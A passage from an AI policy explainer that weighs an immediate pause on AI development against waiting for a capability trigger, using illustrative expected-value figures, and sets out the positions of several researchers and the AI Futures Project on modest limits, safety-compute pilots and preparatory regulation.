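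The table treats the two plans as alternatives, but people could try for a pause now and fall back on the trigger if they fail. With the original figures and a 5 percent chance of success, the combination is worth 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 6.9, or about 7.0 points, barely more than the 6.9 for waiting. If the failed attempt made the trigger plan a tenth less valuable, the combination would be worth only 6.3 points. It would be worth 7.6 if the attempt made the plan a tenth more valuable, for example by getting officials to take the danger seriously. When an immediate pause is unlikely, the attempt's effect on later efforts matters more than its chance of success.

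### Modest limits now and stricter ones later

Limits that start now could give people more time to respond to a trigger. Suppose models will reach a dangerous level six months after they meet the trigger, but declaring that they have met it and stopping development takes eight months. The halt comes two months too late. If limits already in place cut the pace of progress in half, models take 12 months to go from the trigger to the dangerous level, and the halt comes four months before they reach it.

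In August 2026, the AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive pacing would be good once AI reached roughly the level of an "Automated Coder". At that level, companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Members' median forecasts for reaching this level ranged from 2027 to 2030. Partly because their forecasts differed, they disagreed about starting aggressive pacing immediately. Some thought it would clearly be good on balance, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good.

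Pausing now would add time mostly while models are weak, and it might reduce the American lead. But it would also give companies time to improve security before they had more dangerous models for China to steal. If governments instead waited for the Automated Coder milestone, they might change their minds about pausing, or models might pass even more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that this one had been reached.

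All the members supported starting moderate pilots immediately. They thought the most directly useful pilot would require companies to spend 5 to 20 percent of their computing power on safety research, because auditors and companies would have to work out in practice what to publish. If pilots raised the chance of stopping in time from 60 to 75 percent in the example above, the trigger plan would succeed 48 percent of the time instead of 38 percent. Perfect testing would improve it by the same amount.

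By December, the group's position had become stricter. Lifland wrote that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. An early American pause would provide some of that time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal.

Westover suggests several stopgaps that would need no trigger. The government could bar companies from doing AI research with models made in the last six months, or with any made after January 2026. It could also limit the computing power they use for such research to 10 percent of what they used at the end of 2026, or to zero. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security, researchers would develop better ways to assess risk, and governments would seek an international ban. A limit of zero would be close to an unconditional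 pause, so "modest" limits can cover very different policies.

Fist and Khan, who would apply limits only after a trigger, want the government to prepare now by requiring more transparency, building expertise and investing in ways to verify what companies are doing. They worry that a frightened public would otherwise push politicians into badly designed rules, and cite a proposed ban on AI data centers that would also hold back useful applications. Leicht likewise expects policymakers to choose a flawed form of pacing if nobody has designed a better one. Larsen and Dean argue that regulators could write rules faster if companies had already tested a system for reporting how they use their computing power.

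Preparation is useful to both sides, but it doesn't slow AI development by itself. Modest limits do, though they use up some of the lead and political support that defenders of waiting want to save. They could also make a stricter pause less likely if companies used them as proof that the government had already dealt with the problem. A law could guard against this by setting both the first limits and the trigger for stricter ones, so that the stricter limits took effect without a new vote.
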